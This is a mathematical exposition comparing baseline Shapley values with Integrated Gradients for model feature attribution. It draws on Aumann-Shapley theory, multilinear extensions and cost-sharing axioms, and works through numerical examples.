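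The difference is clearest with a single step. If the gradient is sampled only at the explicand, both slopes are $3 \times 6^2 = 108$, and the attributions are $5 \times 108 = 540$ and 108. They total 648, three times the change in the output. This is the gradient shortcut that IG was meant to repair, and it is not a Shapley value of any kind. A single step in the Shapley construction gives 170 and 46, which are complete because they add up to 216, the change in the output.

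If we sample the slope at the end of each of $k$ equal intervals, the average is $18(k+1)(2k+1)/k^2$, which approaches 36 as $k$ grows. The table compares the two procedures.

| Number of steps | Shapley values of steps: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Total | Sampled gradients: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170, 46 | 216 | 540, 108 | 648 |
| 2 | 175, 41 | 216 | 337.5, 67.5 | 405 |
| 10 | 179, 37 | 216 | 207.9, 41.58 | 249.48 |
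| Limit | 180, 36 | 216 | 180, 36 | 216 |

Both columns converge to the same values. The Shapley values always have the right total but divide it differently from IG until $m$ is large. The sampled gradients match IG's ratio of 5 to 1 even with one point, because the two slopes are equal everywhere, so their only error is in the total.

The numerical error also depends on where in each interval the software samples. With ten intervals, sampling at the midpoints gives 179.55 and 35.91, which is much closer to IG than sampling at the ends. The Shapley construction involves no such choice, and its distance from IG at a given $m$ is a property of the attribution itself, not a computational error.

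### Games with a continuum of players

Sundararajan and Najmi only sketch why the refined Shapley values converge. The proof comes from Aumann and Shapley's theory of games with a continuum of players, where the players are the points of an interval and a coalition is a set of points. In attribution, each feature corresponds to a continuum of players, and each player accounts for a negligible part of the feature's change.

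When the players in such crowds arrive in random order, a player arriving at time $t$ joins a coalition that contains exactly a fraction $t$ of every crowd, and so has the same proportions as the full set of players. Marginal contributions therefore become derivatives on the diagonal, and the value of a crowd is the integral of those derivatives. Game theorists call this the diagonal formula. It is the formula for IG when the baseline is at one end of the diagonal and the explicand is at the other.

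Neyman gives a version for finitely many players that applies directly to the step construction. Suppose each feature is rescaled to go from 0 to 1 and $f$ has continuous derivatives. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a maximum step size $\delta$ such that, if all steps are smaller than $\delta$, the Shapley value of each step differs from its proportional share of the feature's diagonal integral by at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of the step. A feature's steps add up to 1, so its total is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The steps needn't be equal, and one feature can have far more of them than another, as long as every step is smaller than $\delta$.

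The same idea can define a value for games that are not smooth. We can divide the continuum of players into finitely many blocks, compute the Shapley values with each block as one player, and repeat this with smaller and smaller blocks. If the Shapley values approach the same limit however we divide the players, that limit is the asymptotic value of the game. Neyman and Smorodinsky (2004), in *Asymptotic Values of Vector Measure Games*, credit Kannai with introducing it in 1966. Kannai, and Aumann and Shapley in their book, proved that smooth games have an asymptotic value and that the diagonal formula gives it.

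Behavior far from the diagonal therefore stops mattering. If two games agree on all coalitions that are nearly perfect samples of the players, they have the same asymptotic value. Similarly, two models that agree in a thin tube around the line from baseline to explicand have the same IG attributions, even if they disagree at every corner of the box except the two at the ends of the line. Baseline Shapley uses only the corners, so it can give the two models completely different attributions.

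### Attributions that carry over between grids

In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) use this convergence to explain neural operators. These networks take a whole function as input, such as the temperature along a rod, and accept it on a grid of any resolution. If every grid cell is a player, halving the spacing on a rod doubles the number of players, and attributions on different grids are not comparable. Stiller and colleagues instead look for a density over space, whose integral over any region is that region's attribution.

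To define the density, Stiller and colleagues cover the input with smooth, overlapping masks that add up to one everywhere. A coalition is a region of space, and it switches each mask on in proportion to how much of the mask lies inside the region. Cutting the area under a mask into smaller cells is then the same as cutting a feature's change into smaller steps. If the network is smooth, the diagonal formula holds, and Shapley values on finer and finer grids converge to it. This allowed them to train a single network on coalitions from grids of several resolutions and have it output the density for any grid.

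In a test on the Burgers equation, a simple model of one-dimensional fluid flow, they multiplied estimated Shapley values by the number of cells and compared them with the density. The scaled values were closer to the density with 128 cells than with 32. However, the density came from their own explainer, so the result shows that the two are consistent more than it independently confirms the limit. The explainer also matched an exact solution for the heat equation, but that equation is linear, so baseline Shapley and IG agree on it at any resolution.

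They also compared IG with reference Shapley values, which they estimated by sampling. On the Burgers equation, the median correlation was 0.999 with 64 cells, 0.997 with 256 and 0.958 with 1,024. On a two-dimensional shallow-water model, it was 0.729 with 64 cells, 0.915 with 256 and 0.898 with 1,024. The rise on the shallow-water model is what we would expect from the limit theorem, but the evidence is weak because the reference values become harder to estimate as the number of cells grows. Stiller and colleagues also attribute IG's good performance on most of their equations to games that are close to additive, for which the path hardly matters.

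The theorem also doesn't quite cover their training procedure. It assumes one fixed set of masks that finer grids cut into smaller pieces, but they use a new set for each grid, with one on-or-off mask per grid point, because they found that this works best.

### When the diagonal runs along a kink

The convergence argument needs slopes that vary continuously near the diagonal, but a kink elsewhere in the box does not prevent convergence. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with explicand (1, 3), the diagonal touches the kink only at the baseline. The first feature's attribution is 1/2 with one step per feature and 2/3 with two, and it approaches 1, its IG attribution, as the number of steps grows.

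With explicand (1, 1), the whole diagonal lies on the kink, so IG is undefined, as it is for the maximum. The Shapley values of the steps still exist, and by symmetry and completeness they add up to 1/2 for each feature at every $m$. Random walks fall on both sides of the kink, and at any moment only the feature with the smaller value can raise the minimum.

The answer is 1/2 even if the two features have different numbers of steps. The dual of a game assigns to each coalition the amount that would be lost if its members left the full group, and Neyman notes that a game and its dual have the same Shapley values. The dual of the minimum is the maximum, so each feature gets the same attribution for both functions. Since $\min(x_1, x_2) + \max(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$, those two attributions add up to 1, and each is 1/2.

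Near a kink, convergence can be very slow. If the explicand is (1, 1.01), IG is defined and attributes the entire change to $x_1$, but halfway along the diagonal $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$ by only 0.005. With $m$ steps per feature, the difference between the features' completed fractions has a standard deviation of about $0.71/\sqrt{m}$ at that point, so it takes 20,000 steps per feature to bring this down to 0.005. With a few hundred steps, the walks still cross the kink constantly, and the attributions stay close to an even split.

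Smoothing the model is another way to deal with kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU in a network with softplus, a smooth function that can approximate ReLU as closely as desired. They prove that IG for the smoothed networks converges to IG for the original, provided that almost none of the diagonal lies on kinks. Their theorem doesn't cover cases where the diagonal runs along a kink, as it does for $\max(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ with explicand (1, 1). In this example, each feature gets an attribution of 1/2 at every level of smoothing, because the slope of softplus at zero is 1/2. Without smoothing, software that takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0 would attribute everything to $x_2$, or to $x_1$ if the same function were written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$.

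With three features, shrinking the steps may not be enough to determine the attributions. Aumann and Shapley showed that a game based on the minimum of three quantities can lack an asymptotic value. The function $\min(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ with explicand (1, 1, 1) shows why. If all three features have $m$ steps, each gets 1/3. Suppose instead that the first feature is refined so much faster than the others that its completed fraction is practically equal to $t$. It is then the lowest of the three only when both of the others are ahead of $t$, which has a probability of about 1/4. In the limit the attributions are 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8, even though the largest step shrinks to zero in both cases.

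### An extension to costs with kinks

Economists needed a rule for such cases because many realistic cost functions have kinks. For instance, a firm that always picks the cheapest combination of inputs may switch abruptly from one combination to another as output grows. *Cost sharing* (Haimanko, 2001) extends Aumann-Shapley prices to these functions with a formula adapted from the game theorist Mertens. The formula averages slopes just off the diagonal over random directions.

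Let $a$ be the vector of demands, and let $X_1, \dots, X_k$ be independent random numbers, one per good. Write $df(p, y)$ for the rate at which the cost changes when one leaves the point $p$ in the direction $y$, and $df(p, y, e_j)$ for the rate at which that quantity changes when $y$ tilts toward good $j$. The price of good $j$ is

$$E\left[\int_0^1 df\bigl(ta,\; (a_1X_1, \dots, a_kX_k),\; e_j\bigr)\,dt\right]$$

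At a point where $f$ is smooth, $df(p, y)$ is linear in $y$, so its slopes are the same in every direction and the formula reduces to the ordinary partial derivative. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ on the diagonal, $df(p, y) = \min(y_1, y_2)$. Its slope in $y_1$ is 1 when $X_1 < X_2$ and 0 when $X_1 > X_2$, so the expected slope is 1/2. For the minimum of three features, the expected slope is 1/3 for each feature.

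The random numbers have to follow a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. When independent Cauchy variables are added, their widths add, whereas for normal variables the variances add. Merging two goods that affect the cost only through their sum therefore leaves the distribution of directions unchanged, so the prices don't depend on how finely the goods are divided. Plain refinement can't guarantee this, as the three-feature minimum showed.

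Haimanko proves that this is the only pricing rule satisfying five axioms, including this consistency under merging, both for piecewise linear costs that never fall as demand rises and for convex costs whose marginal costs never fall as production scales up. A ReLU network whose other layers are all linear is also piecewise linear, but its outputs can fall as an input rises. One can apply the rule to such a network by adding a steep linear function, as Lundstrom and colleagues did to repair Friedman's theorem, and subtracting that function's attributions afterward.

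Splitting features into smaller steps can produce attributions even when the model's output jumps. Let the output be 1 if $x_1 + x_2 \geq 3$ and 0 otherwise, with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (5, 1). The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so sampled gradients attribute nothing to either feature, although the output rises by 1. Baseline Shapley attributes the whole increase to $x_1$, which crosses the threshold with or without $x_2$. A theorem of Neyman on weighted voting implies that, as the steps get smaller, the attributions approach each feature's share of the sum $x_1 + x_2$, which is 5/6 for $x_1$ and 1/6 for $x_2$. Convergence isn't guaranteed for every model with jumps, and Stiller and colleagues caution that one has to check it in each case.

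## When the two methods agree, and what makes them differ

Splitting features into smaller and smaller steps turns Shapley values into IG. We can also leave the features whole and change the model instead. Baseline Shapley for a model $f$ equals IG for a smoother function $g$, which matches $f$ at the corners of the box and interpolates between them. Any disagreement between the two methods therefore comes from how $f$ and $g$ differ away from the corners.

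### Baseline Shapley as IG on another function

Let $t_i$ be the fraction of its change that feature $i$ has completed, so that the baseline is $(0, \dots, 0)$ and the explicand is $(1, \dots, 1)$. The multilinear interpolation of the model's corner outputs is

$$g(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} t_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - t_i)$$

At a corner every $t_i$ is 0 or 1, so only one term of the sum is nonzero and $g$ equals the model's output there. Elsewhere, $g$ is linear in each $t_i$ separately. If each feature $i$ is present with probability $t_i$, independently of the others, then $g$ is the expected value of $v(S)$, where $S$ is the set of features present.

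Sun and Sundararajan credit the construction to Guillermo Owen's *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (1972). Owen defined such a function for any cooperative game and found that applying the Aumann-Shapley method to it gives the game's Shapley value.

To see why, take the partial derivative of $g$ with respect to $t_i$. It compares the output with and without feature $i$, averaged over the possible sets of other features:

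$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial t_i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr] \prod_{j \in S} t_j \prod_{j \notin S \cup \{i\}} (1 - t_j)$$

On the diagonal all the fractions equal the same number $t$, so a set $S$ with $s$ members has the weight $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$. IG integrates over the diagonal, and the integral of this weight is

$$\int_0^1 t^s (1-t)^{n-1-s}\,dt = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

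This is the Shapley weight of $S$. If the features arrive at random times between 0 and 1, it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before feature $i$. Therefore

$$\phi_i(f) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial t_i}(t, \dots, t)\,dt = \mathrm{IG}_i(g)$$

Because IG is linear in the model, subtracting $\mathrm{IG}_i(f)$ from both sides gives a formula for the gap between the two methods:

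$$\phi_i(f) - \mathrm{IG}_i(f) = \mathrm{IG}_i(g - f)$$

The function $g - f$ is zero at every corner, including the baseline and the explicand. By completeness, the features' gaps therefore sum to zero, so switching methods only moves credit from some features to others.

For $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (5, 1), the corner outputs are 0, 125, 1 and 216. In the original units, the interpolation is

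$$g = 25x_1 + x_2 + 18x_1x_2$$

Its slope in $x_1$ is $25 + 18x_2$, which averages 34 along the diagonal, and its slope in $x_2$ is $1 + 18x_1$, which averages 46. Multiplying these averages by the distances of 5 and 1 gives the baseline Shapley attributions, 170 and 46. IG on $f$ itself gives 180 and 36.

The gap formula requires IG to exist for $f$, but baseline Shapley is IG on $g$, which is a polynomial and therefore smooth even when $f$ has jumps. Conditional Shapley is also IG on a smooth function, because the formula for $g$ works with any value function.

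### The functions on which they agree

If $f$ is multilinear, $g$ equals $f$ and there is no gap. This is why both methods gave the same attributions for the firm's spending on an imported good, which is a product of three different features. The methods also agree on any function of a single feature, however curved, because the dummy and completeness axioms give that feature the entire change. By linearity, they agree on every sum of a multilinear function and functions of single features, as Sun and Sundararajan proved.

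This class includes many statistical models. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses the same integral to derive the result for products and applies it to regression models. The main effects can have any differentiable shape, as long as each interaction is a product of different features. A ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so the methods also agree on it whenever no kink crosses the box.

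*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) gives another proof, which uses each of Shapley's axioms once. It starts with a product of some of the features on the unit cube, with the baseline at 0 and the explicand at 1. The features in the product have equal Shapley values by symmetry, the other features have values of 0 by the dummy axiom, and the values add up to 1 by completeness. IG gives the same attributions. Additivity extends the result to sums of products.

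Sun and Sundararajan also proved a converse. If $f$ is smooth and the two methods agree for every baseline and explicand, then $f$ must be the sum of a multilinear function and functions of single features. Their proof relies on the mixed partial derivative $\partial_{12} f$, the rate at which the slope in one feature changes as the other increases. This derivative measures how strongly features 1 and 2 interact at a point.

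With two features, the diagonal cuts the rectangle into two triangles. Stokes's theorem, which turns an integral around a region's edge into an integral over the region, gives

$$\phi_2 - \mathrm{IG}_2 = \tfrac12\left(\int_{\text{below}} \partial_{12} f - \int_{\text{above}} \partial_{12} f\right)$$

where "below" is the triangle containing the corner at which only $x_1$ has moved. For the cube of a sum, $\partial_{12} f = 6(x_1 + x_2)$. Its integral is 55 over the triangle below the diagonal and 35 over the one above, and half the difference is 10, the amount by which baseline Shapley's 46 exceeds IG's 36.

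If the methods always agree, the two integrals are equal for every rectangle. Sun and Sundararajan apply this to a rectangle and to the two half-sized rectangles along its diagonal. Subtracting leaves the two quarters off the diagonal, so $\partial_{12} f$ has the same integral over both. Repeating this with shifted rectangles extends the equality to small rectangles that are far apart, which is possible only if $\partial_{12} f$ is constant. With more than two features, they apply the argument to features $i$ and $j$ while holding the others fixed, so the interaction between $i$ and $j$ may depend on the other features but not on $i$ or $j$.

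For a single baseline and explicand, the methods can agree by coincidence. For the cube of a sum, both give each feature 4 when the explicand is (1, 1), because the features are symmetric.

### A narrower theorem with a similar proof

Ward and colleagues also used Stokes's theorem to prove agreement, but for a smaller class of functions, sums of single-feature functions and two-feature products $m_{ij}x_ix_j$. They describe the agreement as limited to functions built from two-feature products. This is too narrow, because the firm's spending has three factors and Sun and Sundararajan's theorem allows any number.

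The limit comes from the method of proof, which pairs each ordering of the features with its reverse and joins each edge path to the diagonal with a strip of triangles. Reversing the ordering gives the same triangles facing the opposite way. For two-feature products, the mixed derivatives are constant, so the contributions of the two strips cancel and the average over each pair of orderings already equals IG.

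For a product of three features, averaging an ordering with its reverse doesn't generally give the same attributions as IG. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with baseline (0, 0, 0) and explicand (1, 1, 1), the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives all the credit to the third feature, and its reverse gives it all to the first. Their average is 1/2, 0 and 1/2, while IG gives 1/3 to each feature. Averaging over all six orderings also gives 1/3 to each.

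### Credit by exponent

Agreement breaks down when a feature in a product has an exponent other than 1. Write $d_i = x_i - x'_i$ for the distance of feature $i$ from its baseline value, and take $f = d_1^{p_1} d_2^{p_2} \cdots d_n^{p_n}$ with positive exponents that add up to $P$. On the diagonal, every distance is $t$ times its final value, so the slope in feature $i$, multiplied by its full distance, is $p_i\,t^{P-1} f(x)$. The IG attribution is therefore

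$$\mathrm{IG}_i = p_i f(x) \int_0^1 t^{P-1}\,dt = \frac{p_i}{P}\,f(x)$$

Baseline Shapley attributions do not depend on the exponents. The product is zero whenever at least one feature has its baseline value, so every ordering credits the whole output to the last feature switched from its baseline to its actual value. Each feature is last in the same number of orderings, so each receives an attribution of $f(x)/n$.

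With $f = x_1^{100}x_2$, baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1), IG gives 100/101 to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$, while baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each. The exponents don't have to be whole numbers. The rescaled product $\sqrt{u}\,x_2$ has exponents 1/2 and 1, which is why IG divided it into 1/3 and 2/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use IG's treatment of such products in one of their characterizations of the method.

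The rule applies to powers of the distance from the baseline, so other polynomials must first be rewritten in terms of those distances. Take $x_1x_2^2$ with baseline (0, 1) and explicand (1, 2). Since $x_1 = d_1$ and $x_2 = 1 + d_2$,

$$x_1x_2^2 = d_1 + 2d_1d_2 + d_1d_2^2$$

At the input, each feature is at a distance of 1 from its baseline. Under both methods, the first term contributes 1 to $x_1$, and the second contributes 1 to each feature. IG gives 1/3 of the third term to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$, while baseline Shapley divides it equally. The totals for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are therefore 2.33 and 1.67 under IG, and 2.5 and 1.5 under baseline Shapley.

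If all the exponents are equal, IG also gives equal shares. For $x_1^2x_2^2$ with the baseline at (0, 0), the two methods therefore agree for every explicand, although the function is not in the class that Sun and Sundararajan identified. This doesn't contradict their converse, which requires agreement for every baseline as well. With the baseline at (1, 0) and the explicand at (2, 1), for example, baseline Shapley gives 1.5 and 2.5, while IG gives about 1.17 and 2.83.

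Some methods lie between the two. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) puts the features in random order but moves them from baseline to input in groups, using IG within each group. Groups of one give baseline Shapley, and a single group of all features gives IG. For $x_1^2x_2x_3x_4$ with every feature going from 0 to 1, the first feature gets 1/4 from baseline Shapley, 1/3 with groups of two and 2/5 from IG. If the function were multilinear, the group size would make no difference, because all these methods satisfy the axioms that determine how a product is divided among its features.

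### The gap for nearby baselines

When the baseline is close to the explicand, we can approximate a smooth model by the first few terms of its Taylor series around the baseline. Terms of first and second order contain single features or products of two, so they produce no gap. The third-order terms include cubes of one feature and products of three different features, on which the methods also agree. That leaves terms of the form $d_i^2d_j$. IG gives 2/3 of such a term to feature $i$, which is 1/6 more than the half it gets from baseline Shapley. Adding up these differences gives

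$$\mathrm{IG}_i - \phi_i \approx \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(d_i^2 d_j\,\partial_{iij}f - d_i d_j^2\,\partial_{ijj}f\right)$$

where $\partial_{iij}f$ is the third derivative taken twice in feature $i$ and once in feature $j$, evaluated at the baseline. If we halve all the distances, the gap falls to about an eighth, whereas the attributions themselves typically fall to about half.

The formula is exact for a cubic function. The third derivatives of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ all equal 6, so with distances of 5 and 1 the gap is $(150 - 30)/12 = 10$ wherever the box is. If the baseline is (10, 10) and the explicand is (15, 11), the total to divide is 9,576. IG gives 7,980 and 1,596, and baseline Shapley gives 7,970 and 1,606. The gap of 10 is about 0.1% of this total, compared with nearly 5% when the baseline was (0, 0).

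Feng and colleagues derived the attributions for $x_1x_2^2$ from an arbitrary baseline. Subtracting their IG formula for $x_1$ from their baseline Shapley formula leaves $d_1d_2^2/6$, which again depends only on the distances.

These results are relevant to *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, whose purpose is to use IG to approximate Shapley values with less computation. Adding more sample points along the diagonal reduces the numerical error in IG, but it doesn't eliminate the difference between IG and baseline Shapley.

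### The minimum at (5, 1)

For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (5, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. As with the explicand (1, 3), IG gives the entire change to the smaller feature, now $x_2$, and baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each. The interpolation $g = x_1x_2/5$ is smooth where $f$ has a kink, and IG on $g$ also gives 1/2 to each.

The February 2020 preprint of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives different baseline Shapley attributions for this example, 2.5 for $x_1$ and −1.5 for $x_2$. These numbers result from leaving absent features out of the minimum, so that $x_1$ alone gives 5 and $x_2$ alone gives 1. This contradicts the paper's own definition, in which an absent feature takes its baseline value.

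| Treatment of an absent feature | Neither | Only $x_1$ | Only $x_2$ | Both | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes its baseline value of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left out of the minimum | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Baseline Shapley cannot give a negative attribution here. Raising either feature never lowers the minimum, so no step along an edge path has a negative marginal contribution. Schut and colleagues prove more generally that baseline Shapley satisfies non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that rules out negative attributions for functions that never decrease on the way to the explicand.

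The preprint's numbers also conflict with the 2017 paper that introduced IG. In that paper, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan gave each feature a Shapley value of 1/2 for the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). If they had left absent features out of the minimum, the values would have been −0.5 and 1.5.

Sundararajan and Najmi interpret 2.5 and −1.5 as $x_1$ raising the minimum and $x_2$ lowering it. That interpretation makes sense for a different problem, such as one where two suppliers bid 5 and 1 for a contract and the buyer pays the lowest bid. The second supplier's arrival cuts the price from 5 to 1. A supplier who doesn't bid is absent from the list, not treated as bidding zero.

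### Which answer suits which question

Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But what the features represent can often settle the choice.

If a feature can only be on or off, it has no values between 0 and 1. For such features, $x_1^{100}x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ are the same model, because they have the same output for every combination of zeros and ones. Baseline Shapley gives them the same attributions, but IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 in the first and 1/2 in the second. This difference comes entirely from inputs that can never occur, which is a strong reason to prefer baseline Shapley. Ward and colleagues make a similar point about a sports team, where it is meaningless to ask how the team would do with half a player added.

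For continuous features, an explanation may need to account for the function's behavior between the corners. Suppose a signal passes through 100 identical filters and one different filter. If each identical filter lets through a fraction $x_1$ of the signal and the other lets through a fraction $x_2$, the output is $x_1^{100}x_2$. IG gives each of the 101 filters the same credit, which is reasonable if they all open together. If one switch controls the 100 identical filters and another controls the last one, the signal passes only if both are on, and an equal split between the switches is easier to defend.

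IG is better suited to a model that adds up amounts of the same thing. For example, if the model cubes the sum of two inputs, 5 and 1, IG attributes 180 and 36 to them, while baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi consider IG's attributions somewhat more principled because they are in the same ratio as the inputs.

For the minimum, it is harder to choose between the two answers, because both are useful. Suppose each cake takes one cup of flour and one egg, and a kitchen has five cups of flour and one egg, so it can make one cake. IG gives the egg all the credit, which correctly identifies the ingredient in short supply, but its zero for flour doesn't mean that the kitchen could do without flour. Baseline Shapley gives half the credit to each ingredient, which reflects that a cake needs both. Its answer would be the same with a thousand cups of flour, so it doesn't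 show the surplus.

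## The axioms each method satisfies and the uniqueness theorems

Axioms can also guide the choice between baseline Shapley and IG, but completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry don't distinguish the two methods, because both satisfy all four. So does every weighted average of the two. For example, for $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), baseline Shapley attributes 170 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$, while IG attributes 180 and 36. Weighting baseline Shapley by 0.3 and IG by 0.7 gives 177 and 39. The weight on baseline Shapley can be any number between 0 and 1, so infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms. Further axioms are needed to single out one method, and economists had already found suitable ones in their work on dividing costs.

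### Friedman and Moulin's theorem

Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, studied cost-sharing methods that are additive in the cost function and satisfy dummy. By the representation theorem, these are the averages over monotone paths. They considered four further axioms:

- Scale invariance: changing the unit in which a good is measured doesn't change anyone's share. The version for models, affine scale invariance, also covers changes of the zero point, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit.
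- Demand monotonicity: an agent who demands more never pays less. For models, if the output never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value never lowers its attribution.
- Average-cost pricing: if the cost depends only on total demand, everyone pays the same price per unit. The version for models is called proportionality.
- Upper bound: if the cost depends only on total demand, no agent pays more than the whole cost would be if everyone demanded the same amount as that agent.

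Only three pairs of these four axioms are compatible with additivity and dummy, and no three of the axioms are. Under additivity and dummy, the methods that satisfy scale invariance and demand monotonicity are the random-order values, which average over edge paths. The Shapley value is the only one of these that also satisfies symmetry. The Aumann-Shapley method, which is IG, is the only method that satisfies scale invariance and average-cost pricing, and serial cost sharing is the only one that satisfies demand monotonicity and the upper bound.

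Moulin and Shenker had introduced the serial rule for a single good in *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992). With $n$ agents, the one with the lowest demand, $q_1$, pays $1/n$ of the cost of $nq_1$ units. The agent with the next lowest demand, $q_2$, pays the same amount plus $1/(n-1)$ of the extra cost of raising everyone but the first agent from $q_1$ to $q_2$, and so on. If the cost is the cube of total demand and two agents demand 5 and 1 units, the agent with the smaller demand pays 4. This agent's share is 46 under baseline Shapley and 36 under IG, both far above the upper bound of $2^3 = 8$.

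Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, explains that the three methods correspond to three ways of rationing a scarce good. Suppose supply grows gradually from nothing to the total of all claims. If every claimant always has the same percentage of their claim, the allocations trace the diagonal, as in IG. If everyone gets equal amounts until their claims are met, the allocations trace the serial path. If claimants are served in full one at a time, in random order, the allocations trace a random edge path, as in baseline Shapley.

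### Why the other pairs conflict

Short arguments for the two-feature case explain most of the theorem. Take a function that equals 1 when $x_1 \geq a$ and $x_2 \geq b$, and 0 otherwise. This function is discontinuous, but the same argument works for a smooth approximation. On any monotone path from zero, the feature that reaches its threshold last receives the full attribution of 1. Feature 1's attribution is therefore the probability that it reaches its threshold last on a path drawn from the method's distribution, and demand monotonicity requires that this probability not fall when $x_1$ rises.

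If the method is also scale invariant, paths have the same shape in every box, so the probability depends only on the fractions $a/x_1$ and $b/x_2$. Raising $x_1$ makes $a/x_1$ smaller, and a feature reaches a smaller fraction of its change sooner, so the probability of coming last can't rise either and must be constant. The same argument applies to the second feature. Feature 1 is therefore as likely to reach 1% of its change after feature 2 has finished as to finish after feature 2 has covered 1%. This is possible only if one feature always completes its change before the other starts, which makes every path an edge path.

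Average-cost pricing conflicts with demand monotonicity. It requires that when the features have covered a total distance $s$, feature 1 has covered $s\,x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$ on average. Raising $x_1$ therefore makes feature 1 advance faster. For some thresholds, feature 1 is then less often the last to reach its threshold, so it loses credit.

The upper bound contradicts average-cost pricing. When the cost is the cube of total demand, the upper bound limits the smaller agent's share to 8, while average-cost pricing sets it at 36. The upper bound also conflicts with scale invariance, though less obviously. Suppose that the first agent demands 1,000 times as much as the second, and that the cost is zero until total demand exceeds $2x_2$. The upper bound on the second agent's share is then zero, so this agent must be fully served before the first has received more than 0.2% of its demand. Scale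 invariance requires the same order of service in every box, but the upper bound requires the opposite order in boxes where the first agent's demand is much the smaller.

Scale invariance and average-cost pricing together determine the attributions for every power of a weighted sum, because rescaling the features turns the weights into ones. Every polynomial is a combination of such powers. For example,

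$$x_1^2x_2 = \tfrac16\left[(2x_1 + x_2)^3 - 2(x_1 + x_2)^3 - 6x_1^3 + x_2^3\right]$$

At the explicand (1, 1), the first cube is 27, and $x_1$ gets two-thirds of it, or 18. The second cube is 8, and $x_1$ gets half of it, or 4. $x_1$ also gets all of $x_1^3$ and none of $x_2^3$. By linearity, the attribution to $x_1$ is $(18 - 8 - 6)/6 = 2/3$, which matches the IG formula. Polynomials can approximate any smooth function together with its slopes, so IG is the only method that satisfies these axioms for smooth functions.

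### Where IG breaks demand monotonicity

Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and $x_2 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0.5$, IG attributes the whole output of 0.5 to $x_1$ because it is the smaller feature along the straight path from the baseline. If $x_1$ rises to 2, the output rises to 1, but $x_2$ is now the smaller feature along the path, so the attribution to $x_1$ falls to 0. Baseline Shapley gives $x_1$ half the output in both cases here, so its attribution rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

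IG's attribution to a feature can fall as that feature increases, even when the function has no kink and rises with the feature. For example, two electrical resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of $x_1x_2/(x_1 + x_2)$, which is smooth for positive values and rises with each of them. With $x_2 = 1$, IG's attribution to $x_1$ falls from 0.25 at $x_1 = 1$ to about 0.19 at $x_1 = 3$ and 0.09 at $x_1 = 9$, while baseline Shapley's rises from 0.25 to 0.375 and 0.45.

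Baseline Shapley satisfies the axiom because the value of feature $i$ appears only in the first term of each marginal contribution, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. If the model never decreases in that feature, raising its value can't lower the first term. Under IG, raising one feature changes the direction of the straight path from the baseline to the input, so the method evaluates the gradient at different points.

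### Changing how a feature is encoded

Both methods satisfy affine scale invariance. For IG, measuring a distance in meters instead of kilometers multiplies the change in the feature by 1,000 and divides the slope by 1,000. For baseline Shapley, the outputs at the corners of the box stay the same.

Serial cost sharing fails even this test. If we measure the first feature of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ in units five times as large, the function becomes $(5u + x_2)^3$ and the explicand changes from (5, 1) to (1, 1). Both features now increase at the same rate until they reach the explicand, so the serial path is the diagonal and the attributions change from 212 and 4 to 180 and 36.

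Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, proposed a stronger axiom, ordinality, which requires shares to stay the same under essentially every increasing transformation of a measuring scale, including nonlinear ones. Baseline Shapley satisfies it, again because the corner outputs don't change, and Sprumont used it to characterize the Shapley-Shubik method. IG does not satisfy it. For example, recording the first input as $x_1^2$ instead of $x_1$ changes the IG attributions for $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 each.

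Wang and Zhu (2002), in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing*, repeat an example of Sprumont's about travel to a common destination from two places, A and B. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the distances, the cost in time is $t_1 + \sqrt{t_2} + t_1\sqrt{t_2}$. When both distances are 1, the total cost is 3, and the Aumann-Shapley method charges A 5/3 and B 4/3. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are instead the travel times for the same journeys, the cost becomes $t_1 + t_2 + t_1t_2$ and the charges are 3/2 each. The Shapley-Shubik charges are 3/2 each whether we use distances or times.

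Wang and Zhu note that no additive method that satisfies dummy can satisfy both ordinality and average-cost pricing. Ordinality implies scale invariance, and by Friedman and Moulin's theorem, the only such method that satisfies both scale invariance and average-cost pricing is Aumann-Shapley, which isn't ordinal.

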